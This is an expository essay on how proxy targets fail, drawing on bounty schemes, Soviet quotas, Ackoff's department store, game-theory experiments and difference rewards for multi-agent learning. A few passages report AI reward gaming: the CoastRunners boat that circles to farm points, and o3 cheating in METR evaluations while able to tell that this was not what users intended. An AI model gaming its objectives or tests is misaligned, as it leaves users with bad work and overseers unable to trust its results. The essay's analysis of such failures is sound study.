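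*Newsweek* reported the story as fact in 1957 and placed the factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga. In its version, the factory made only small nails under the first quota and only large nails under the second, and never made medium ones because neither quota favoured them. This is more believable than a nail that needs a crane, but no known factory record or planning document supports it, and the magazine may have repeated a three-year-old joke. The cartoon doesn't show that the story is false, since cartoonists often exaggerate real events. Economists have documented Soviet plants that preferred heavy products when output was measured in tonnes, so the nail factory is probably a caricature of a real problem.

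The nail factory story is about gaming, because the manager knows that builders need a range of nails. Much like Bostrom's programmers when they amend the smile goal, the planners replace one measure with another, and the factory finds the cheapest way to meet that one too.

### Boats and trains

The boat race did happen, and there is a video of it. According to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim of the game is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but it awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The researchers assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race, so they used the score as a proxy for winning.

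Two OpenAI researchers, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, published the result in December 2016. The program steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but on average it still scored about 20% more than human players. This was literal satisfaction of one goal rather than gaming as defined earlier, because the program had learned only from the score and had no information that its developers wanted it to win a race. o3, by contrast, could report to METR that its plan was not what the user intended.

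The railway story has the least support of the modern examples. According to *AI's Impact on Finance*, academics at the University of Oxford asked an AI to design a rail network in which trains did not crash, and its solution was to stop the trains from running. The only source given for the story is a *Telegraph* article of 7 January 2024. No Oxford paper describing the experiment has come to light, so readers cannot check what the system was, how it scored its designs, or whether anyone ran it. Wei Jiang of Emory University, an author of the chapter containing the story, retells it in *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. That version attributes the experiment to "a team" without mentioning Oxford, and calls the story an anecdote.

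The chapter's next example comes from what it calls a "thought piece", in which an AI cuts the energy Google uses to cool its data centres by 40%. Google did announce that figure, in 2016. In the next paragraph, the AI has found it can save energy by dimming the lights, which makes the building slightly less safe for staff. This part is hypothetical, but the chapter tells it in the past tense too, so a reader could easily take it all for one real event.

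A documented train simulation resembles the railway story. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest, sponsored by the Swiss, German and French railways, to steer trains across a simulated network. Each train loses one point for every time step until it reaches its station. If two trains meet head-on, they block each other for the rest of the run. A train may also stay off the network. Some participants added their own rewards and penalties to help their programs learn. Laurent and colleagues warn that if the penalties were too strict, the trains could learn "to never enter the grid". They offer this as general advice and don't describe a run in which it happened.

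Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, a train's journey takes 40, and a train loses one point for each step before it arrives. A train that stays at home loses 100 points. A train that sets out has a 75% chance of arriving and losing 40 points, and a 25% chance of getting stuck and losing 100. It loses 55 points on average, so it should set out. If the programmers add a penalty of 200 points for getting stuck, the average loss from setting out rises by 50, to 105, and the train does better by staying at home. Any penalty above 180 has this effect. The programmers are right to discourage blockages, but they have penalised a blocked line too heavily compared with a train that never runs.

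The competition's official score didn't have this flaw, because a plan that kept every train at home scored zero, the lowest possible mark. The winning reinforcement-learning teams all penalised blockages, but they also gave a bonus for arriving. They also limited the number of trains on the network at once, so holding some trains back was part of a good solution. Under the rules in AIcrowd's *Flatland Environment*, a guide to the simulation, a train that never departs counts as cancelled and incurs a penalty that depends partly on the length of its journey. A large enough penalty would remove the incentive to keep trains at home.

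### What the stories can support

An invented story can show that a failure is possible. If somebody claims that a goal is safe as long as everyone approves of it, one counterexample refutes the claim, provided it is coherent. Loosemore denies that the story of the machine that puts everybody on a drip is coherent. The train arithmetic is more useful here than the Oxford anecdote, even though its figures are made up, because a reader can check every step.

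Even true stories can't show how common a failure is, because people retell the bounty that went wrong and forget the ones that worked. To estimate a rate, a researcher has to start with a whole set of cases and count the failures, as METR did for o3's cheating. The Bombay government's reasoning in 1877 shows why the rate matters. Fayrer estimated in 1878 that snakes killed more than 20,000 people a year in India. Whether higher rewards would have reduced that number depended partly on how many of the extra snakes people would breed and how many they would catch in the wild, and officials had no evidence about either.

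The stories are also limited as explanations of organisations. The table applies the test from the first section, which is whether the aim would still fail if everyone met the target honestly and as intended.

| Story | Status | Failure it shows | Result of meeting the target honestly and as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midas | Myth | Literal satisfaction | A rich king who can still eat |
| Croesus | Legend about a real king | None of the three | There is no target to meet |
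| Sorcerer's apprentice | Fiction | Literal satisfaction | One full tub of water |
| Paperclip maximiser | Thought experiment | Literal satisfaction | A productive factory |
| Cobra bounty | Rumour about a real scheme | Gaming | Fewer cobras |
| Hanoi rat bounty | Documented event | Gaming | Fewer rats |
| Nail factory | Joke, later told as fact | Gaming | Nails in useful sizes |
| Boat race | Documented experiment | Literal satisfaction | A boat that tries to win |
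| Railway AI | Anecdote without a primary source | Literal satisfaction | Trains that run without crashing |

None of these stories shows a conflict between targets. Nearly all of them have a single target, and the nail factory's two quotas apply one after the other. Nobody in the railway story sets a target for service, though the story may look like a clash between safety and service. Adding a service target would help, as a penalty for cancelled trains does in the simulation.

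That makes the stories a poor guide to a firm like the table-maker. A manager who learned about targets from the cobra and nail stories would look for a cheat or a bad measure, and the table-maker has neither. The stories can still explain how one department goes wrong. An example needs at least two targets at once, and people who pursue them honestly, to explain how a firm can lose even though several of its departments succeed. The management theorist Russell Ackoff's story of a department store has both.

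## How an aim is divided into targets that then conflict

*Management Misinformation Systems* (Ackoff, 1967) describes a department store in which one department bought goods and another priced and sold them. Management judged each department by a different measure. A shopkeeper who does both jobs needs no such measures. Knowing why larger organisations divide their aims helps explain how the store got into trouble.

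### Why organisations divide their aims

The standard explanation comes from Herbert Simon, James March and Richard Cyert, who worked in the 1950s and early 1960s at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Simon began from "bounded rationality", the idea that people can take in and work through only a small part of what a fully rational choice would require. Nobody can plan a large firm's prices, stocks, staffing and deliveries at once. Morecroft (1981), in *System Dynamics*, writes that firms therefore break the problem into pieces and give each piece to a unit as a subgoal, a smaller goal meant to serve the larger one. He adds that the scheme works perfectly only if the subgoals don't conflict, which nobody can guarantee when the units depend on each other.

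Subgoals also narrow what people notice. In *Organizations* (1958), March and Simon argued that members of a unit come to judge proposals by their own subgoal, even where it conflicts with the wider organisation's goals. They have little reason to look further, because information about their own unit is easy to get and fairly certain. They also save effort with rules of thumb. Morecroft's example is firms that set prices by adding a customary percentage to their costs instead of estimating the profit at each possible price.

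*Content and process* (2023), a review of this research, takes two conditions for conflict between units from March and Simon. The first is that the units need to make some decisions together, because they depend on each other's work or share resources. The second is that they have either different goals or different views of the facts. Two managers who both want profit can therefore clash if one expects a boom and the other a slump.

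In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Cyert and March argued that firms never fully resolve such conflicts but find ways to operate despite them. One way is local rationality, in which each unit solves its own problem by its own standard and the firm doesn't insist that the solutions fit together. Another is to attend to goals in turn, so that the firm never has to decide which matters more. The table-maker from the first section might favour long production runs until customers complained, then rush their orders through until costs rose, and then go back to long runs.

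Taking turns works tolerably well if the neglected goal can wait, but firms may treat goals that can't wait differently. *Content and process* describes a 2019 study by Gaba and Greve, which found that airlines responded more strongly to poor safety results when their profits were low. According to the review, a firm in danger of failing gives priority to whatever it thinks its survival depends on, and an accident could put a weak airline out of business.

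Cyert and March's other device is slack, meaning spare money, time or space. If the table-maker had owned an empty barn, it would have paid no rent for storage, and its two departments' changes would have gained it £9,000 a month instead of losing it £3,000. Slack can hide a conflict like this for years, but selling the barn to save money would expose it.

At about the same time, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, approached the problem from the perspective of analysts who recommend decisions. In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, McKean (1953) developed his colleague Hitch's argument. He used "sub-optimization" in its milder, original sense and noted that even individuals do it. For example, a person may set separate budgets for food and clothes, then choose a pair of shoes without reconsidering what to spend on food.

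A department may judge its choices by a test that conflicts with the firm's. One of McKean's examples is a sales department that tries to maximise the ratio of sales to selling expense. Suppose the first £1,000 of expense brings in £20,000 of sales and a second £1,000 would bring in £10,000 more. The second £1,000 would lower the ratio from 20 to 15, so the department doesn't spend it. If the firm keeps 30% of each sale before selling expenses, it forgoes £2,000 of profit.

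McKean advised departments to use the test that top executives would use if they had time to examine the problem themselves. Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, likewise thought that analysts could cut a problem down to a workable size and still reach valid conclusions if their low-level test was consistent with the higher ones. (The next section sets out when that holds.) Consistency can be hard to achieve when working from a low level. Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, described ends and means as a hierarchy with no essential difference between its levels, and wrote that an analyst often can't help at a low level without also working on the objectives above it.

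### Four routes to conflict

Two targets that can be met separately may be impossible to meet together because they need the same resource. Suppose a publisher's book and magazine departments share a press that runs for 100 hours a week, and each needs 60 hours to meet its target. Whichever department reserves the press first will meet its target, and it has no reason to give way even if the other's work is more valuable. The conflict is harder to see when the resource seems to be free. McKean describes a delivery department with trucks already standing idle. The true cost of using them is whatever another department could have done with them, but that cost appears in nobody's accounts. He thought this mattered more in government, especially the armed forces, than in private firms, where market prices give some guidance.

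Managers' time and attention are shared resources too. According to *Content and process*, Obloj and Sengul found in 2020 that the more other goals a firm pursued at once, the less likely it was to improve its market share, costs or exports. They did not find this for revenue or profit margins. The review suggests that those two depend less on the other goals, so the number of targets may matter less than how much they compete.

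A unit can also meet its target by moving costs to another unit. In McKean's example, a delivery department looks for the cheapest way to get parts to customers within 48 hours and considers only its own costs. If it starts sending some parts by truck, other departments may no longer have enough goods to fill a railway wagon, and would then pay a higher rate to send them. McKean compares this with a factory that burns soft coal and raises its neighbours' laundry bills. The department may also ignore benefits to others, such as the advertisements its trucks could carry for the sales department.

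Supermarkets face a version of this problem with individual products. *Management Misinformation Systems* (Lyytinen and Grover, 2017), which revisits Ackoff's paper of the same title, mentions a loaf of bread that the British supermarket chain Tesco sold at a loss. Tesco kept selling it after finding that it attracted customers who spent heavily on other things. A bakery department judged only by its own profit would have had good reason to drop the loaf.

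Units may also do harm by reacting to each other. Morecroft analyses Jay Forrester's model of a growing manufacturer, which is based on a case study of an electronics company. The marketing department spends a fixed share of sales revenue on salespeople, without checking whether the factory can fill the extra orders. The factory adds capacity only when deliveries take longer than its working goal for delivery time, and customers order less as the wait grows. A successful sales campaign therefore lengthens the wait and drives customers away, which reduces the pressure on the factory to expand.

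The factory's working goal also drifts, because it is a weighted average of the delay management wants and the delay the firm has become used to. If management wants delivery in two months, recent deliveries have averaged four, and the two figures have equal weight, the working goal is three months. A three-month delay then triggers no expansion. Each department follows a sensible rule using information it can easily get, but together they can turn away customers whom a larger factory could have served.

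The last route is a constraint that applies to the whole organisation but that no unit was given. Suppose a theatre's fire certificate allows 300 people in the building. One evening the box office sells 220 tickets, the restaurant takes 60 bookings from people who aren't seeing the play, and the education department invites 40 schoolchildren to a workshop. Each department has stayed within the capacity of its own room and done well by its own target, and the building is 20 people over its limit. (Teams of AI agents can lose a constraint in much the same way when they divide up a task.)

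The theatre can fix this by giving each department a share of the 300. Constraints are a poor remedy, though, when the target itself is wrong. Hitch discusses planners who arrange warships in a screen around merchant ships and judge each arrangement by its chance of keeping enemy submarines out. Leaving every ship in harbour would probably score best. If the planners forbid that, an extremely dense screen scores best, but then there will be few screens and perhaps too little shipping will cross the Atlantic. The planners could add another constraint, but Hitch advises them to distrust any test that needs repeated patching and to remember that the screens exist to keep shipping moving.

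### The department store

Ackoff wrote for designers of management information systems, many of whom, he thought, wrongly assumed that better communication between departments would improve the performance of the whole organization. His counterexample was a department store he had come across. The buying department decided how many of each item to stock and was judged by stock turnover, the rate at which the store sold and replaced its stock, so unsold goods counted against it. The selling department set the prices and was judged by gross sales, the number of items sold times their price.

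Both managers had a chart for each item showing the expected demand at every price, along with an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate. The example below follows Ackoff's steps with invented numbers. At a price of £p, the store expects to sell 100 − p units of an item, and the optimistic estimate is 120 − p. Each unit costs the store £20.

Selling starts with a price of £50, which maximises expected gross sales, p(100 − p). Running out of stock would hurt its results but leftovers would not, so it asks for 70 items, the optimistic figure. Buying knows that selling always asks for the optimistic figure and doesn't want to be left with the surplus, so it orders 50, the number it expects the store to sell.

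Selling learns of this and raises the price to £70, at which optimistic demand exactly matches the smaller stock of 50 items. Buying learns of the increase, expects to sell only 30 items, and orders 30. The table shows the rest of the exchange, with gross sales and profit calculated as if demand were exactly as expected.

| Price set by selling | Optimistic demand | Buying's order | Gross sales | Profit |
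|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | 70 | 50 | £2,500 | £1,500 |
| £70 | 50 | 30 | £2,100 | £1,500 |
| £90 | 30 | 10 | £900 | £700 |
| £110 | 10 | 0 | £0 | £0 |

The store would make its highest profit, £1,600, by selling 40 items at £60 each. Selling's target alone causes the first £100 of the loss, because gross sales don't subtract what the goods cost. The managers' reactions to each other cause the rest. A director who watched only profit would get no warning from the first price rise, because profit is £1,500 both before and after it.

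Both managers understand what the store wants from their departments and pursue their targets honestly, yet their efforts defeat both the targets and the store's aim. The selling department's results collapse along with the profit, and the buying department ends up with no stock to turn over. At the table-maker, by contrast, both departments succeeded by their own measures while the firm lost money.

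The real store never reached the last line of the table. According to Ackoff, it prevented the collapse by forbidding the two departments to communicate, so each had to guess what the other was doing. He admitted that he had caricatured the case, but held that its essentials were intact. He compared the departments to competing companies, which nobody would expect to cooperate more because they had better information about each other. He concluded that when units are judged by unsuitable measures that bring them into conflict, communication between them may hurt the organisation.

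### Two replies to Ackoff

Alfred Rappaport replied in 1968 that the amount of information managers receive may not be the main issue. He argued that full communication may well serve an organisation whose incentives are appropriate and don't conflict, so designers of information systems need to consider incentives too. This account of his reply comes from *Communication Structures, Incentive Systems and Coordinated Decision Making* (Dilla, Leatherwood and Boland, 1989), which later tested it.

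Ackoff could have accepted most of this. His conclusion applied only to units with unsuitable measures, and he wanted organisations to examine those measures before letting units share information freely. He also recommended charting how an organisation makes its decisions, partly because the charts often show that people are making connected decisions separately, and help identify better measures. The practical disagreement is therefore about what to do while the measures still conflict, which Ackoff's store handled by keeping its units from communicating.

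The second reply comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Dilla and colleagues object that Ackoff's managers ignore how their actions affect each other. In the invented example, the selling manager could work out that the buying manager will order 100 − p items whatever the price. Gross sales will then be p(100 − p), so raising the price from £50 to £70 will probably reduce them by £400. Even high demand wouldn't prevent a loss, because the buying manager will have ordered only 30 items. A selling manager who thinks one step ahead therefore leaves the price at £50, and the spiral never starts. If the store also judged the selling manager by profit, the manager would choose £60 and the store would earn the full £1,600.

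A lack of communication can even make matters worse, as Dilla and colleagues show with a different set of numbers. In their game, each item costs 50, the seller earns half the gross margin (the price minus the cost, times the number sold), and the buyer earns points for turnover. If the managers can't communicate, the game has one equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither manager could improve on alone), in which the seller charges 105 and the buyer orders 250 items. A lower price would only attract customers whom the store couldn't serve from such a small order, and a larger order would probably leave stock on the shelves at such a high price.

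Now suppose the buyer learns the price before ordering. The seller can lower it to 90, knowing that the buyer will see this and order 350 items. The seller's expected score rises from 6,298 to 7,000, and the buyer's from 3,769 to 7,000. Communication helps because a price cut can win a bigger order only if the buyer hears about it. Dilla and colleagues argue that a seller who announces a price first will do at least as well as one who doesn't, but they don't show that the same holds for the buyer. The buyer gains in this game because the seller's best price is lower when it is announced than when it isn't.

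### The experiment

People may not think ahead as well as game theory assumes, so Dilla and colleagues tested the argument on 120 business students. The students worked in 60 pairs, each made up of a buyer and a seller, and each pair ran a simulated store for 18 periods. In each period, the computer randomly set demand to high, medium or low. The students earned points that converted into cash, at a rate intended to pay each about $15 for two hours.

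Half the pairs had conflicting incentives, under which the seller earned points for gross margin and the buyer for turnover. The other half had shared incentives, under which the two managers split the gross margin equally after paying a charge for unsold stock.

Within each scheme, ten pairs decided without communicating. In another ten, the seller sent the buyer a price before the buyer ordered. In the last ten, much as in Ackoff's story, the seller requested a quantity, the buyer answered with a planned order, the seller revised the price, and the buyer placed the final order. The table gives averages over all 18 periods.

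| | No communication | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conflicting incentives** | | | |
| Gross margin | 13,408 | 14,267 | 14,211 |
| Stock turnover | 4.77 | 6.02 | 6.40 |
| Price | 97.2 | 93.6 | 91.6 |
| Items ordered | 320 | 357 | 362 |
| **Shared incentives** | | | |
| Pay per manager | 6,516 | 7,583 | 7,498 |
| Share of the best possible result | 83% | 96% | 96% |

Communication improved results under both schemes. With conflicting incentives, the pairs that communicated earned about 6% more gross margin than the silent pairs and had about 30% higher turnover. With shared incentives, the pairs that communicated earned about 16% more pay than the silent pairs. If communication had no effect, a difference as large as the one in gross margin would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and differences as large as the other two would arise much less often. The number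 of messages made no detectable difference under either scheme.

Ackoff's spiral did not appear. The pairs that communicated charged less and ordered more than the silent ones, the opposite of what would be expected if Ackoff had been right about these managers. Under conflicting incentives, prices also tended to fall and orders to rise over time.

The students were not perfect strategists either. With conflicting incentives, the silent pairs did somewhat better than the equilibrium prediction, mainly because the buyers' turnover was higher. When these pairs could communicate, the buyers did slightly worse than predicted. With shared incentives, two perfectly rational managers could have found the best price and order without communicating, but by the last six periods the silent pairs had reached only 89% of the best result, compared with 98% for the pairs that communicated.

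Several features of the experiment made a spiral less likely than in Ackoff's store. The sellers earned points for gross margin instead of gross sales, so they had a reason to care about costs. After each period, the managers could see each other's decisions and pay. The software also ended every exchange after a fixed number of messages, whereas Ackoff's managers could have kept adjusting until they bought and sold nothing. Finally, the researchers used numbers for which game theory predicts a gain from communication, and they limit their conclusion about conflicting incentives to such cases.

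Lyytinen and Grover argue that real firms have also moved away from the conditions Ackoff described. They say managers are now responsible for processes that span several departments, and that sharing data more often leads them to define problems and make decisions together. For example, the consumer-goods company Spectrum Brands combined personnel and financial data to settle conflicts between hiring and staff costs. They still think incentives influence whether people share data and how they use it. Their evidence is mostly interviews and examples from the business press. A firm that adopts measures spanning several departments changes its incentives as well as its communication, so these examples can't show which change helped.

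Ackoff's warning therefore holds only in a weaker form. Communication may do harm when managers react to each other without thinking ahead, but the experiment doesn't support silence as a general remedy. Pairs with conflicting incentives earned about 6% less gross margin when they could not communicate. The payoffs in Dilla and colleagues' game do confirm Ackoff's point that the measures come first. The highest gross margin a pair could expect under conflicting incentives was 16,520. The equilibrium yields 76% of that without communication and 85% with it, so even two managers who share information and foresee everything earn the store 15% less than it could have made.

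The buyer's target accounts for that loss. At a price of 90, the store would do best to stock 500 items, since in this game it recovers the full cost of anything it doesn't sell. But ordering 500 instead of 350 would cut the buyer's turnover score from 7,000 to 3,529. However clearly the seller explains the store's interests, a buyer who wants a good score will still order 350.

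## When separate targets add up to the overall aim

The buyer in Dilla and colleagues' game would have halved their own score by ordering what the store needed. That can't happen if every change that raises a unit's score also helps the whole system. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then researchers at NASA, call a target that meets this condition "factored". They built a theory around the condition in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), which is about designing large groups of learning programs.

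### What factoredness requires

A unit's target is factored if any change in that unit's action, with all other units' actions held fixed, raises the unit's score exactly when it advances the overall aim. In symbols, g(x) > g(y) exactly when G(x) > G(y), where g is the unit's score, G measures the overall aim, and x and y are any two situations that differ only in that unit's action.

This condition is hard to meet, because pursuing the target has to serve the overall aim whatever the other units are doing. At the table-maker, letting customers choose their delivery date adds £5,000 a month to profit while the workshop builds each table shortly before delivery. Once the workshop has switched to long runs, the same change lowers profit by £7,000, from a gain of £4,000 to a loss of £3,000. A manager who tested the sales target before the workshop switched would have found nothing wrong with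 it.

The condition is easy to meet when units don't affect each other. Suppose a firm owns a bakery and a garage in different towns, and its profit is the sum of theirs. If the bakery earns £100 more, the garage's profit stays the same, so the firm earns £100 more. Now suppose the two share a car park, and the bakery earns its extra £100 by covering half of it with café tables. If this cuts the garage's profit by £60, the firm still gains £40, so the bakery's target still serves the firm's aim. If it cuts the garage's profit by £150, the firm loses £50 even though the bakery's score rises. Effects on other units therefore break the condition only when they are opposite to the unit's own result and larger than it.

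Separate targets can add up to the overall aim and still defeat it when pursuing one makes the others harder to meet. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of drivers who each want to arrive quickly, where the overall aim is the sum of their individual results. A driver who joins a busy road saves some time but slows everyone behind, and when all the drivers do this they cause a rush-hour jam. Wolpert and Tumer suggest changing the drivers' individual goals, for example by fining those who misuse carpool lanes.

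Factored targets don't guarantee the best result either. Suppose the table-maker judges both departments by the firm's profit. If the workshop switches to long runs first, profit rises by £4,000, and sales then leaves delivery dates alone because changing them would now lower profit. The firm could gain £5,000 if sales changed the dates and the workshop went back to short runs, but neither move would help on its own. Factoredness stops a unit from gaining at the expense of the whole, but the units may still have to agree on a joint change.

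### A firm with two divisions

The next example uses the same demand and cost as the invented department store (100 − p items sell at a price of £p, and each costs £20), so a single decision-maker would again charge £60 and make a profit of £1,600.

Now suppose the firm has a making division and a selling division, and head office judges each by its own profit. The making division sells to the selling division at an internal price of £w, and the selling division charges customers £p. The selling division's profit is (p − w)(100 − p), so its best price is halfway between w and 100. The making division can predict this, so it expects to sell (100 − w)/2 items. Its own profit is (w − 20)(100 − w)/2, which is highest when w is 60, so it sets w at 60. The selling division then charges £80.

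| | One decision-maker | Two divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal price | None | £60 |
| Retail price | £60 | £80 |
| Items sold | 40 | 20 |
| Making division's profit | n/a | £800 |
| Selling division's profit | n/a | £400 |
| Firm's profit | £1,600 | £1,200 |

The firm loses a quarter of its profit although each division did its best, and customers pay more as well. Economists call this double marginalisation, because each division adds its own margin. The divisions' profits add up exactly to the firm's, as the drivers' results do, so a check of the accounts would find no fault. The loss comes from a cross-effect of the selling division's price on the making division's profit. With the internal price at £60, raising the retail price from £60 to £80 increases the selling division's profit from nothing to £400 but cuts the making division's from £1,600 to £800, so the firm loses £400 overall.

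Head office can fix this by judging the selling division on the firm's profit minus a fixed baseline of, say, £1,200. Its score is then (p − 20)(100 − p) − 1,200. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which price is best, so the division charges £60 and the firm earns £1,600 again. The division scores £400, the same as before, so a manager whose pay depends on the score loses nothing. The internal price no longer affects what customers pay and only moves profit from one division's books to the other's.

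*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general rule that every "difference utility" is factored. A difference utility, which AI researchers also call a difference reward, is the overall aim minus any term that doesn't depend on the unit's own action. When the unit changes its action, the subtracted term doesn't change, so the unit's score and the overall aim move by the same amount.

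The baseline may vary with anything except the unit's own choices. The making division's actual profit fails this test because it depends on how many items the selling division sells. Head office might subtract it anyway, perhaps thinking this fairer because the selling division didn't earn that profit. That would leave the selling division's own profit as its target, and the retail price would go back to £80.

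### Seeing one's own effect

The simplest factored target is the overall aim, given to everyone. This works in a firm with two divisions, but it gives people in a large organisation very little guidance. Suppose a chain has 100 similar shops whose profits rise and fall independently. The random variation in the chain's total profit is ten times that of a single shop, so a manager judging by the total needs a hundred times as much data to detect the same effect. If the manager could tell from a year of the shop's own figures whether a new layout works, it would take about a century to tell from the chain's.

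Wolpert and Tumer call the missing quality "learnability". They measure it by comparing how much a unit's score changes when that unit acts differently with how much it changes when other units do. A target is perfectly learnable if only the unit's own action affects it. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that, in general, a system can't be both factored and perfectly learnable for all its units. For the table-maker, for instance, a target that depends only on what sales does must always rank flexible delivery dates the same way, but whether they help the firm depends on the workshop.

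Designers can still improve learnability by choosing a suitable baseline to subtract. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains that this removes some of the noise that other units create. One such target is the "wonderful life utility", named after the film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. It is the overall aim minus what the aim would have been if the unit had been absent or had done some fixed thing instead. For a shop in the chain, the subtraction leaves the shop's own profit, because the other 99 would have earned the same without it. When units do affect each other, somebody has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Partly for this reason, *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) calls difference rewards, as targets of this kind are known, a partial solution. It says they need privileged information and scale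 poorly.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies the same trade-off in teams of language models. Each model answers a question, a program called a router picks one answer, and only that answer receives a mark. Developers can give the mark to every model, which trains them in the right direction on average but is noisy. Giving it only to the model whose answer the router picked is less noisy but can reward the wrong thing.

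Suppose the router picks the first model's answer 80% of the time and the second's 20%, and a right answer scores 1. If both answers are right, the team would score 1 with or without the first model, so that model contributes nothing. Rewarding only the model whose answer is picked would still give it 0.8 on average, for displacing an equally good answer. If only the second answer is right, the team scores 0.2 on average but would score 1 without the first model, so that model contributes −0.8. Rewarding only the model whose answer is picked would give it 0 instead of a penalty.

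Ben-Gal and Tong also prove that one fixed number per member can account for the results of every possible group only if the members never interact. For the table-maker, for example, flexible delivery dates are worth £5,000 or −£7,000 depending on the workshop, so no single figure describes what the sales department contributes.

In their experiments, small language models learned to solve school mathematics problems. Before training, one measure of a model's contribution was 41% as noisy as the shared mark in teams of three and 9% as noisy in teams of nine. In the three-model teams, training on contributions brought no clear advantage. In the nine-model teams, the researchers trained copies of the same model on different signals. Copies trained on their contributions did better than copies trained on the shared mark in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one of the faster training speeds, 4 of 10 copies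 trained on the shared mark ended up clearly worse than before training, while none of those trained on contributions did.

This supports the point about noise but doesn't test the point about cross-effects. The router in the nine-model teams picked answers at random, so no model could displace another by writing a more attractive answer. Rewarding only the winner does no harm under those conditions, and the contribution measure didn't clearly beat it. Estimating contributions can also add noise. When a trained router picked some models far more often than others, one estimate was about 15 times as noisy as the shared mark, because it relied on the rare picks of the other models.

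### Correcting one target at a time

Changing one target was enough to repair the two-division firm, but when an organisation has several flawed targets, correcting one of them can make the whole worse. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). In standard theory, an economy does as well as it can only if it meets a set of conditions, such as prices being equal to the cost of producing one more item. They showed that if the economy can't meet one of these conditions, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best policy.

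Customs unions are a well-known case. Abolishing the tariffs between two countries removes an obstacle to trade, but it may leave them poorer if they keep their tariffs on everyone else, because their importers may switch from a cheap outside supplier to a more expensive one inside the union.

The two-division firm can go wrong in the same way. Suppose head office fixes the internal price at £60 and judges the selling division by gross sales, as Ackoff's store did. The division charges £50, sells 50 items, and the firm earns £1,500. But the division pays £60 for each item it sells for £50, so its own books show a loss of £500. Head office sensibly decides to take costs into account, and judges the division by its own profit instead. The division raises its price to £80, and the firm's profit falls to £1,200.

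The old target made the retail price too low because it ignored costs, but the internal price overstates costs, so the retail price becomes too high once the division has to count them. While the firm had both faults, they largely cancelled out. If the internal price had been £20, the true cost, the same correction would have raised the firm's profit to £1,600. In this example, the correction helps if the internal price is below £40 and does harm if it is above.

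The theorem means that nobody can tell from one target alone whether correcting it will help, however obvious its flaw. It doesn't imply that partial corrections usually fail.

### Giving everyone several goals

Managers often respond to a flawed target by adding more targets. Marshall Meyer, who studies performance measurement, found that firms commonly have fifty to sixty top-level measures. But the economist Michael Jensen argued that telling managers to maximise several things at once leaves them with "no way to make a reasoned decision". *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) contrasts these two observations and uses a computer simulation to examine how having several goals affects an organisation in which everybody wants the same thing.

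Their simulated firm makes 24 yes-or-no decisions, divided equally among four departments, and has between one and eight goals. Each possible decision contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 to each goal, so a choice that is good for one goal may be bad for another. The firm's score on a goal is the average of the 24 contributions, and its overall score is the average across goals. In each of 250 periods, a department tries reversing one decision and keeps the change only if no goal's score falls. The researchers ran every version 250 times.

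A firm started at about 0.5. When decisions didn't affect each other, it reached about 0.66 with one goal and 0.58 with two. With eight goals it made no progress.

A short calculation reproduces these figures. Reversing a decision has an even chance of helping any one goal, and when it does, the average gain is a third. With several unrelated goals, the reversal has to help all of them.

| Number of goals | Chance that a change harms no goal | Expected final score |
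|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.583 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 0.521 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 0.501 |

With eight goals and 24 decisions, most firms therefore have no acceptable change to make. Part of the fall is unavoidable, since one decision can't suit eight unrelated goals. Even a manager who averaged the goals would reach only about 0.56. Ethiraj and Levinthal checked for this in a smaller version of the model by comparing scores with the highest possible score, and found a similar pattern.

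They then gave the managers fewer goals to pursue at once, in a version of the firm whose decisions did affect each other. Some firms pursued one goal throughout, some pursued one at a time in turn, and some gave each department its own goal or pair of goals. All of them outperformed firms whose managers tried to satisfy every goal at once, even though the researchers still scored them on every goal. The three methods did about equally well with four goals, and separate departmental goals did best with eight. In firms that took goals in turn, overall performance dropped sharply after each switch.

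This is a real argument for separate targets, but it depends on managers rejecting a change that greatly helps seven goals if it harms the eighth even slightly. Ethiraj and Levinthal defend this with evidence that people struggle to weigh unlike things against each other, and even to treat money in different household budgets as interchangeable, but they concede that the problem becomes trivial if managers can add up the effects. Real managers are probably somewhere in between, since most would accept a slightly longer delivery time for a much cheaper product. The total freeze at eight goals is therefore an extreme case, though the general tendency seems plausible.

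The advantage of separate departmental goals also shrank when the departments' decisions affected each other more, because each department kept undoing the others' gains. That fits with factoredness. Separate goals give people something clear to act on, and they help most when cross-effects are small. Texas McCombs' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* draws on research into companies that pursue both profit and a social purpose. It similarly recommends separate units when the two kinds of value come from different activities that need different skills, and a single unit when one activity produces both.

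### Measuring conflict between indicators

Van de Poll (2026), in *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations*, proposes an index of conflict among the effects of any recurring practice, such as an approval step or a shared computer system. An analyst lists the practice's effects on each performance indicator, weighted by how much the organisation values that indicator. The sum of these effects is the practice's direction, D. The sum of their sizes, ignoring plus and minus signs, is its magnitude, M. Conflict is C = 1 − |D|/M, which is 0 when all the effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel out completely.

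These are some of van de Poll's invented examples, each with two indicators.

| Practice | Effect on first indicator | Effect on second indicator | Direction | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| B | +1.5 | +1 | +2.5 | 0 |
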